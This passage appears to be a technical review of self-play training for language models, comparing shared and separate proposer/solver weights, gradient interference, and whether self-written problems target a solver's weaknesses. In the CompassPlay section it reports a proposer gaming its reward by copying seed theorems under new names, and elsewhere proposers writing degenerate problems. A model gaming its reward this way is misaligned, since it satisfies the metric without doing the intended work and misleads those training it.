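A frozen proposer that still saw the target theorems did better than this trained one. But it fell behind the full system because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote, leaving fewer useful ones.

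Removing only the Guide had a milder effect on the solver. The researchers estimate that this version would eventually prove 65.5% of the theorems, compared with 67.1% for the full system. The problems became strange, though. Over 80% of them ended up with conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length.

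These results weaken any inference from a solver's final score to its proposer's knowledge of where the solver will fail. A proposer can become very good at writing problems its solver often fails, and the solver may still score low on outside tests because it gained nothing from those problems.

### One set of weights against two

Tool-R0 shows the largest effect. Sharing weights lowered its average from 47.84 to 30.42, only 5.57 points above the untrained model, which removed about three-quarters of the gain from self-play. In this system, even a frozen proposer was much more useful than one trained on the solver's weights. The comparison covers only one small model, and the loss may be smaller elsewhere.

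The loss was smaller for R-Zero. Huang and colleagues compared their usual two-model system with a version in which one four-billion-parameter model is both proposer and solver. The table gives average scores on maths tests and the share of the solver's voted answer keys that Gemini judged correct.

| Iteration | Score, two models | Score, one model | Correct keys, two models | Correct keys, one model |
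|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 47.31 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 46.95 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 45.57 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 43.89 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The one-model version peaked after its first iteration and the two-model version after its third, although the one-model version stayed above the base model's score of 42.57. The first gap between the two versions, 0.75 points, could easily be noise, since the paper gives the two-model version's score after three iterations as 49.93, 49.12 and 49.07 in different places. The 3.55-point gap after the third iteration is less likely to be noise.

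Huang and colleagues suggest that a model which writes and answers its own questions becomes overconfident, and that this makes its voted answers less accurate. The same figures could also be explained by a proposer that knows its solver's weak points and writes questions on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. The voted answers would then be less accurate because the proposer was well informed, and the solver would get worse from training on them.

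Vaguer questions could also explain the wrong keys. A weaker solver is less likely to explain them in the first iteration, when the test scores were close but the accuracy of the keys already differed by 7.6 points. To separate the remaining explanations, Huang and colleagues could give each version's questions to both solvers and calculate the own-solver advantage. They could use a stronger model to check the keys and discard flawed questions.

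Other systems offer less evidence on whether to share weights. SGS uses separate weights, and the researchers note in a footnote that sharing them is possible but that they did not explore it. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for both roles, in models of up to 30 billion weights. One role writes programs that simulate interactive tasks, and the other learns to act in them. At the largest size, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best system trained on a fixed set of such programs. So sharing weights doesn't always ruin training, but this comparison doesn't show whether separate weights would have done better.

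### How two rewards can interfere

The usual explanation for why sharing weights hurts performance is gradient interference. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to change the weights to raise an expected reward fastest. In a shared-weight system, the solver's reward has one gradient, g_S, and the proposer's has another, g_P. A joint update adds them, so training each role also changes the other.

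For a small update, the solver's expected reward changes by about

η(g_S · g_S + g_S · g_P),

where η sets the size of the update. The dot means that we multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the results. The term g_S · g_S is the solver's gain from its own training, while g_S · g_P is the effect of the proposer's training on the solver. If g_S · g_P is negative, the proposer's training undoes some of the solver's progress. If it is positive, the proposer's training helps the solver, which is what people mean by transfer between roles.

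In a toy network with two weights and a solver gradient of (3, 1), the solver's own term is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

| Proposer's gradient | Effect on the solver (g_S · g_P) | Solver's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | −4 | 6η |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 18η |
| Separate weights | 0 | 10η |

The standard methods treat the solver's pass rate as a fixed score for a problem, and change the weights only to make the text of that problem more or less likely. So even though the proposer gains when the solver fails, this training doesn't teach the network to fail on purpose. Any harm to the solver is a side effect, because the weights that make unusual problems more likely are also used to produce answers.

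Acikgoz and colleagues think the side effect is severe in tool use, where the proposer has to explore an enormous range of possible requests and the solver has to be exact. They argue that the conflicting updates make the network lose what it learned in each role. This is plausible, but their evidence is the drop in accuracy, which other problems with joint training could also cause. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that interference between tasks may be why training their proposer added so little.

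The Absolute Zero Reasoner compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, then rescales the difference by how much those rewards vary. This stops one role from dominating the updates merely because its rewards are larger or more variable, but it doesn't help if improving the two roles requires moving the same weight in opposite directions.

Chae and colleagues found that about 46% of the weights in the seven-billion-weight Absolute Zero Reasoner were the same as in its base model. Self-play had changed more of the network than ordinary reinforcement learning did in comparable models. This is consistent with the two roles relying on partly different weights, but a count of changed weights can't show whether the roles conflicted over any of them. Measuring g_S · g_P during training would test this more directly and show whether interference grows as the problems become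 harder.

### Transfer between roles in OPT-Zero

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* makes the strongest case for sharing, and its ablations partly support its claim of transfer between the roles.

The best evidence of transfer between the two roles comes from a version in which only the proposer was trained. Its average solving score across six tests was 69.1, compared with 56.2 for the base model. This gain must have come through the shared weights, because training a proposer with separate weights could not have changed the solver. Training only the solver also affected the proposer, increasing the share of its problems that came with correct code.

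The two roles require much the same skill, which probably explains the transfer. OPT-Zero's proposer writes a story about a planning problem, a mathematical version of the problem and a program that solves it. The solver reads the story and must produce the mathematical version and the program. When the proposer no longer had to write programs, the share of all test questions answered correctly fell from 90.3% to 87.1%. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered it to 84.3%. About half the benefit of training the proposer therefore seems to depend on practice at writing programs.

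But overlap between the roles doesn't guarantee transfer. Tool-R0's proposer also has to write the correct tool call, which is the solver's whole job, yet sharing weights was harmful. None of these OPT-Zero ablations gives the roles separate weights, so they show that transfer occurs but not that it outweighs the interference.

As the first section noted, this transferred skill is different from knowing where the solver fails, and OPT-Zero gives its proposer little reason to learn this. The proposer's reward depends on a problem's structure, such as the number of variables and how the constraints connect them. The solver's results affect only the targets for that structure, which the system bases on recent problems of medium difficulty.

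Unlike the Absolute Zero Reasoner's prompt, OPT-Zero's indicates that the proposer and solver are the same model, since it calls for a task that is "challenging but solvable for yourself". Across 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts at 55.7% of the problems that had passed the system's mathematical check. It succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and seven or eight times on the other 12%.

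A proposer with a good sense of what it could solve should have done better than that, but other factors may explain part of the result. The prompt also asks for a problem harder than an earlier one, and the reward favours elaborate structure. The check covers only the mathematical version, not the story, so a story that omits a necessary number would leave the solver with an impossible question. Some of the 55.7% are probably broken problems.

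The researchers also tried training the proposer to prefer problems that the solver got right between 25% and 75% of the time. The resulting models averaged about 69.8 across the six tests, compared with 75.1 without proposer training. This version used a different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples, so the choice of target may not have caused the lower score. Still, as with SGS, training the proposer on its solver's pass rates did not produce a better solver.

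### Does the model know best what data it needs?

Acikgoz and colleagues write that "the model itself knows best what data it needs". They base this on a comparison with models trained on four existing collections of 4,000 to 210,000 tool-calling examples each. Those models averaged between 43.60 and 46.06, while Tool-R0 averaged 47.84 without using any of the collections.

But in Tool-R0, the proposer and the solver are separate models that are identical only at the start. The proposer learns which tasks to write from the solver's results. The solver attempts each proposed task eight times, and the proposer gets the highest reward when between a quarter and three-quarters of the attempts are correct. The solver also rates how much sense each task makes, and its attempts later help decide which tasks enter the training set. A proposer from another model family could use this information equally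 well.

Users also help choose the tasks by setting the distribution from which the system draws the subject area, type of conversation, number of tools and number of calls in the proposer's instructions. This may matter, because Acikgoz and colleagues attribute Tool-R0's success partly to broad coverage. They measured how similar each training set was to the five tests, and Tool-R0's tasks were the most similar on average and the most evenly spread. A good list of subjects could achieve much of that without any knowledge of the solver's weak points.

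In the shared-weight version, the model writes its own training tasks, and it scored 30.42, below all four existing collections. Interference could explain that score, so it doesn't refute the claim about knowledge, but it does mean that the claim's best evidence comes from the version where the proposer is a separate model. Replacing that proposer with a different model of similar ability, while keeping the same solver and feedback, would test the claim. Tool-R0 trained both Qwen and Llama models, but each proposer wrote for a solver from its own family.

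### Separating knowledge from interference

Sharing weights can change a solver's final score in several ways at once. As a rough approximation,

score with shared weights − score with separate weights = K + T − I,

where K is the benefit of any inside knowledge the proposer has, T is the benefit of transferred skill and I is the cost of interference. For Tool-R0 the left-hand side is about −17.4. That fits a proposer with no useful knowledge and an interference cost of 17.4 points. It fits equally well with knowledge worth 5 points and an interference cost of 22.4. R-Zero's figures have the same ambiguity, with the accuracy of the answer keys as a further complication.

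These experiments do not rule out useful inside knowledge, but they make it a weaker practical reason for sharing weights, because the drawbacks of sharing outweighed any benefit in both direct comparisons. OPT-Zero shows that T can be substantial, so if a shared-weight system did beat a two-model one, the extra practice could explain the result, and we would still have no evidence that the proposer could predict where its solver fails.

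A different arrangement would remove both T and I. At the start of each round, the experimenter would copy the solver's current weights and use the copy as a separate proposer. The proposer would then have everything the solver's weights contain, but its training could affect the solver only through the problems it writes. For comparison, the experimenter would run the same solver with a proposer copied from the original base model and with one from another model family, giving all three proposers the same feedback.

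The copy of the current solver might still write better problems because it has become more skilled overall, so the experimenter would also need a second solver to measure the own-solver advantage. The first round of R-Zero or Tool-R0 begins with such a copy, so a first version of this test would need no self-play training.

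## Do self-written problems match weaknesses measured on outside tests?

No study appears to have directly compared the problems a self-play proposer writes with the mistakes its solver makes on outside tests. The closest evidence comes from systems that give the proposer information about what the solver needs, drawn from the solver's graded attempts, gradients or measured improvement. In most comparisons, this trains a better solver than rewarding the proposer for writing difficult problems. But a proposer with different weights could use the same information, so these results don't show that sharing weights helps.

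A problem can be hard for a solver without exercising the skills it lacks. Suppose a solver traces simple programs well but is poor at probability. A proposer could write a program that cuts up and rejoins a string thirty times, and the solver might get the output wrong half the time. If the pass rates were equal, the Absolute Zero Reasoner would give this problem the same reward as a program about drawing coloured balls from a bag, even though only the second program would give the solver practice in probability.

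### Recording failures before writing problems

*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures a solver's weaknesses before writing any new problems. It first trains the solver for 200 steps on human-written problems, such as the 12,000 in the MATH collection, and records how often the solver gets each one right during training. A problem counts as a weakness if the solver's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and tends to fall over time. *SwS* measures weaknesses during training because an untrained model also fails many problems it quickly learns to solve.

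A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then lists the concepts behind each failed problem and writes new problems that combine concepts from the same category. Weaker categories get more problems. If N is the total number and Fᵢ is the solver's failure rate in category i, that category's share of the work is

Nᵢ = N × Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ).

The table applies this formula to the error rates that Liang and colleagues report for one seven-billion-weight solver. (SwS uses rates of persistent failure instead of ordinary error rates, so its actual shares would differ.)

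| Category | Solver's error rate | Share of new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate algebra | 41.3% | 24.0% |
| Precalculus | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Geometry | 33.2% | 19.3% |
| Counting and probability | 28.8% | 16.7% |
| Number theory | 13.6% | 7.9% |
| Prealgebra | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Algebra | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Two large models check the quality of each new problem. A reasoning model answers the problem several times, and the system keeps it only if at least half the answers agree. Finally, the solver attempts the problem, and the system keeps it if the solver's accuracy falls within a target range, for example 25% to 75%. This last filter discards any new problem that the solver always gets wrong, even though SwS starts from persistent failures. The solver then trains for another 600 steps on the original problems and about 40,000 new ones.

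A self-written problem can also fail to test the weakness that inspired it. One failed problem involved two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane, and the concepts drawn from it included distance in three-dimensional space. One of the resulting problems, which the solver got right half the time, asks for the distance from a point to the centre of a circle, given two tangents. This is plane geometry, so it offers no practice with three dimensions. Another, which the solver got right 6% of the time, requires a line through the centre of a circle to be tangent to that circle, which is impossible. The accuracy filter would reject this problem as too hard, without detecting the flaw.

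### Did the targeting help?

Liang and colleagues compared SwS with a solver trained for the same number of extra steps on the original problems. Across eight maths tests, SwS raised the average from 46.7 to 56.7 for a seven-billion-weight model and from 60.7 to 68.4 for one with 32 billion. These gains are large, but the comparison solver received no new problems, so they could come from 40,000 fresh problems with carefully checked answers, whether or not those problems addressed the solver's weaknesses.

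Isolating the effect of targeting would have required a third solver, trained on 40,000 new problems written without regard to the solver's failures. A similar comparison used existing problems from Big-Math, a large collection. One solver trained on problems chosen because they resembled the solver's failures, and another trained on a random set of the same size. The solver trained on the chosen problems did better on the tests, including the competition-level ones.

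Difficulty may explain part of that difference, because the solver quickly mastered the random problems and then learned little more from them. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues varied only the difficulty of their synthetic problems. Easy problems produced fast gains that soon levelled off, while hard ones produced gains for longer. A fairer test of targeting would compare the targeted problems with random ones that have the same pass rates.

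SwS stands for "Self-aware Weakness-driven problem Synthesis", but "self-aware" here means only that the system uses a record of the solver's results. It doesn't ask the solver what it is bad at or examine the solver's activations. In the main experiments, a Llama model writes the problems for Qwen solvers, so the proposer and solver don't share weights or even belong to the same model family.

Liang and colleagues also tried using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for every stage of the process. Its average score rose only from 56.6 to 57.8. Its accuracy over 32 attempts fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on one set of competition problems and from 22.3% to 17.8% on another. The researchers suggest that a model of this size doesn't write complex enough problems. The gain isn't directly comparable with the larger ones because the solver and its original training problems were different, but it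 is no evidence that a model is especially good at writing problems that target its own failures.

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses a similar method. It lists the skills missing from a model's failed answers to validation questions, then has a separate teacher model write new questions that need those skills. Here too, marked answers supply the information about what the solver lacks.

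### A written summary of the solver's mistakes

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of failures with shared weights. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes and attempts software repair tasks. A second model reads the logs of earlier attempts, both successful and failed, and turns recurring patterns into short written "skills". The proposer writes a task based on one of these skills and some real code. The system then runs the task's tests to check that the task is valid and solvable.

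After three rounds, Socratic-SWE's solver fixed 50.4% of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, up from 42.6% at the start. A version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner adapted to the same work reached 44.4%. Without its written skill summaries, Socratic-SWE reached 46.2%, though the same network still served as both proposer and solver. The summaries therefore gave the proposer useful information that it did not get from its weights alone.

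Replacing them with human-written skills gave 48.0%. So roughly half the benefit came from having any list of skills, and the rest from basing the list on the solver's attempts.

The researchers also varied which model wrote the summaries. The solver scored 49.8% when Qwen3.5-9B summarised its own attempts, 50.4% with a larger Qwen model and 51.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each increase is only three faults out of 500, so the order could be chance. But if a model had much inside knowledge of why it failed, it should have scored higher with its own summaries, and there was no sign of that.

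### Why equal pass rates can hide different value

A pass rate measures how often the solver fails a problem, but not what the solver would learn from it. *CompassPlay* replaces the usual reward for difficulty with an estimate of how much training on a problem would help with a chosen set of reference problems. *Socratic-SWE* had used a similar reward three months earlier, but *CompassPlay* compares this kind of reward more directly with a reward for difficulty.

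Like the earlier calculation of interference between roles, the estimate compares two gradients, but here they are gradients of the solver's loss, which falls as the solver gives more probability to a correct solution. The gradient for the new problem is g, and the average gradient for the reference problems is g_ref. If their dot product, g · g_ref, is large and positive, practice on the new problem should also help with the reference problems. If the gradients are at right angles, that practice does almost nothing for the reference problems, however hard the new problem is.

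The dot product also grows with the length of g, so a problem could score highly just by having a large gradient. To prevent this, CompassPlay divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients as the proposer's reward:

cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Suppose a toy solver has two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). The solver gets each of three problems right in four of eight attempts.

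| Problem | Gradient | Reward for difficulty | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (20, 0) | 0.5 | 60 | 0.6 |

The Absolute Zero Reasoner would reward all three equally. The dot product favours C because its gradient is long, while the cosine favours A. With one training run for each measure, the solver trained with the cosine scored 2.3 points higher on coding tests and 3.0 points higher on maths tests than the one trained with the dot product.

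The training program uses the solver's weights to compute these gradients, but the proposer receives only a single number as its reward. A proposer with separate weights could receive the same number, so success with this reward would not show that the proposer has internal access to information about the solver.

The reward also applies only when the solver gets a problem right in some but not all of its eight attempts. In the coding experiment, a problem the solver fails every time gets a fixed penalty, even if its gradient points in an ideal direction.

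### What the gradient reward achieved

In the coding experiment, one Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model is both proposer and solver, working on the same kinds of Python problem as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The reference set is 32 maths problems from MATH with correct solutions. The proposer never sees these problems, and the solver never trains on them. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training.

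| Training | Runs | Coding tests | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver rewarded, proposer not | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Proposer rewarded by CompassPlay | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

CompassPlay beat the reward for difficulty on all eight tests, but results varied widely between runs. If we treat the runs as independent, its lead on coding is about 3.5 times the standard error (the typical error from having so few runs), and its lead on maths is about 1.5 times that error. The evidence of a gain is therefore stronger for coding, although the reference problems were all maths.

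The comparison with an unrewarded proposer is weaker because that version had only one run. On MATH500, the test most like the reference problems, the unrewarded version scored 66.1% and CompassPlay 63.3%. About four-fifths of CompassPlay's overall maths lead over that version comes from AMC23, which has only 40 questions.

Computing the gradients also takes time. A full CompassPlay run used 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty-based reward. After 60 GPU-hours, the two methods scored almost the same on coding (57.2 and 57.4) and maths (47.1 and 46.9). At 69 hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths. Much of CompassPlay's final advantage therefore came with extra computation, though the other method was no longer clearly improving by the end of its run.

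The choice of reference problems matters more to the question of weaknesses than these margins do. The researchers did not limit the 32 problems to ones the solver fails. Before self-play, the model solved 53.4% of MATH500, so it could probably already solve many of the 32. The reward therefore favours practice that helps with maths in general rather than practice that repairs a measured weakness.

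One way to test targeting would be to build two reference sets of the same size and on the same topics, one from problems the solver consistently fails and one from problems it usually solves. If the set of failed problems led to better results on other problems of the kind the solver fails, the benefit would come from targeting weaknesses. If both sets worked equally well, the gradient would mainly be keeping the proposer close to useful maths.

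### Copying a theorem the solver has already proved

*CompassPlay* also tests its reward on Lean proofs, using separate DeepSeek-Prover models as proposer and solver. The proposer sees a "seed" theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. The reward uses the gradient on the solver's proof of the seed instead of an outside reference set.

The proposer could easily earn a high reward by repeating the seed with different names, because the new proof and its gradient would be almost the same as the seed's, putting the cosine close to 1. Eligible problems are those that the solver proves in some but not all attempts, excluding the easiest in each batch. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible problems were near-copies of their seeds. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% were exact copies apart from names and spacing. With a reward for difficulty, fewer than 1% were near-copies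 by iteration 40.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the words and symbols of the new theorem and those of its seed, so an exact copy scores zero. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. This version took 93 iterations to prove as many target theorems as the reward for difficulty did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But after 150 iterations the totals were close, with 2,031 of 3,323 theorems proved by this version and 2,010 by the reward for difficulty, and each method had only one run.

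The seed is a theorem the solver has proved, so the reference gradient represents something the solver can already do, at least sometimes, and is a poor guide to what it lacks. The original system, SGS, instead showed its proposer theorems that the solver had not yet proved. CompassPlay needs a correct proof to compute the gradient, and the solver's own proofs are the easiest to obtain. To use theorems the solver hasn't proved, it would need proofs from an outside source.

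### Rewarding measured improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start from a much clearer weakness. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in several maths collections and kept the problems it never solved. These included 719 from MATH and 1,428 from HARP, a collection of American competition problems. They used half of each set to guide training and the other half for testing.

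Their system, SOAR, uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that writes problems with answers and a "student" that trains on them. In each round, the teacher writes four batches of 64 problems. For each batch, the student trains for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for the batch is

accuracy after training − accuracy before training.

If the student solves one of the 64 hard problems before training and three afterwards, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. Because such small changes are noisy, the system repeats the training four times and averages the results. The student then returns to its earlier weights, unless recent rewards have been high enough for the system to keep an improved version.

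The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt lists broad topics, such as geometry and number theory, and asks for a challenging problem. The teacher learns what helps only through the reward.

Sundaram and colleagues compared this with a teacher rewarded only for difficulty, by the Absolute Zero Reasoner's formula. They then trained new students on the hard problems plus 128 others from different sources. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts solved a hard problem from the half kept for testing.

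| Source of the 128 extra problems | Hard MATH problems | Hard HARP problems |
|---|---|---|
| No extra problems | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Teacher rewarded for improvement | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Random problems from MATH | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Random problems from HARP | 23.0% | 8.7% |

The difficulty-only teachers were less useful on average and less reliable. Problems from one of the three produced little or no progress on any of the collections. Their problems were also much less varied. By one measure, 128 of them contained about 11 distinct kinds, compared with 35 from the untrained model and 32 to 35 from teachers rewarded for improvement. A teacher that repeats one kind of moderately hard problem can score well on the difficulty reward without covering most of its student's weaknesses.

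This comparison may exaggerate the problem for systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Sundaram and colleagues gave every problem in a batch of 64 the batch's average reward, which makes it harder for the proposer to learn which problems were good. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards each problem separately, shows its proposer earlier programs and asks for something different. These choices may all help keep its problems varied.

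SOAR's teachers had an advantage even though only about a third of their problems had correct answers, compared with 55% for the difficulty-only teachers. One likely reason for this difference in correctness is that the difficulty reward is zero unless the student matches the teacher's answer at least once, which happens more often when the answer is right. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a student that has stopped improving. That may not hold for a student that is already learning well.

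But the last two rows of the table make it doubtful that SOAR's teachers found problems suited to what this student lacked. Random human-written problems from MATH, which nobody had chosen for this student, worked at least as well as the teachers' problems on both tests. The teachers' problems also helped with a third collection, OlympiadBench, that had played no part in their rewards. This suggests that the student benefited from a good range of easier maths, which might have helped many other models too.

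Some batches from the untrained teacher also worked well, and training mainly made good batches more common. The untrained teacher started as an exact copy of the student, so it may have had some information about what would help the student. Using a different model as the teacher, as suggested earlier for Tool-R0, would help settle whether it did.

*CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR because it found no public code. After 109 GPU-hours, the rebuilt version scored 42.2 on coding and 33.2 on maths, below the untrained model's scores. This is weak evidence against SOAR because *CompassPlay* ran it once, for only 20 rounds, and changed five parts of the method to fit its own system. The run does show why rewarding measured improvement takes so much compute, since each round required 16 separate training runs and produced at most four different reward values for 256 problems.

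### The missing comparison

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a study of how a model's skills change when it trains on problems it wrote. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled the skills needed for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then estimated which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered using DINA, a statistical model from education research. DINA assumes that a student can normally solve a problem only with all the required skills, but allows for careless slips and lucky guesses.

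After training on its own problems, the model got better at some skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, and worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a "polarization of competence" and argue that a model left to itself writes too many problems on what it already does well, which would mean its problems tend to miss its weaknesses.

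But they measured the model's skills after training, not the topics of the problems it wrote. The weak skills could also have declined because the problems on those topics were poor, or because training on other topics made the model worse at them. The model also got no reward for finding its own failures, so the result is best treated as a baseline for a proposer that hasn't been trained to find them.

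Their own system, KITE, puts the measured weaknesses into the model's prompt, makes its wording less predictable and keeps problems on which the model's answers differ moderately. This filter also tends to drop problems on which the model is confidently wrong. For a four-billion-weight Qwen model, KITE raised the average on four tests from 71.1 to 72.9, while a standard method without this guidance reached 71.5. Because KITE changes several things at once, this difference doesn't show how much the targeting contributed.

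Other self-play studies describe the problems their proposers write without comparing them with the solver's weaknesses. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) counts questions at each level of difficulty and finds that its proposer moves from harder questions towards moderate ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* records how often the solver succeeds on its own problems. *Search Self-play* (2025) comes closer to a comparison by sorting its proposer's questions by topic. The mix of topics stayed balanced throughout training while the questions got harder. If the proposer had been targeting a few weak topics, the mix should have shifted, although the proposer could still have been targeting weak points within each topic.

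A direct comparison would not require much new machinery. Researchers could sort a proposer's problems into the categories of an outside test and calculate

M = q₁F₁ + q₂F₂ + … + qₙFₙ,

where qᵢ is the share of its problems in category i and Fᵢ is the solver's error rate there on the outside test. With the seven error rates in the SwS table, a proposer that spread its problems evenly would score 24.6%. One that wrote half its problems about algebra and spread the rest evenly would score 16.9%. A proposer that followed the SwS formula would score 31.2%.

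A rise in M during training would show that the problems were shifting towards the solver's weak categories. The solver's pass rate on the proposer's own problems can't show this. But a rise in M would not show that the proposer had inside knowledge of its solver, because *Strangers to Themselves* found that mostly the same academic subjects are hard for different models. A proposer could score well by writing more precalculus problems for any solver.

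Comparing types of error would probably reveal more than comparing topics. Two solvers might both miss 40% of precalculus problems, one because it mixes up the signs of angles and the other because it forgets restrictions on a function's inputs. Researchers could label the mistakes each solver makes on an outside test, then check whether each proposer's problems provoke its own solver's characteristic mistakes more than the other solver's. To rule out feedback, they would have to collect the problems before either proposer received any results.
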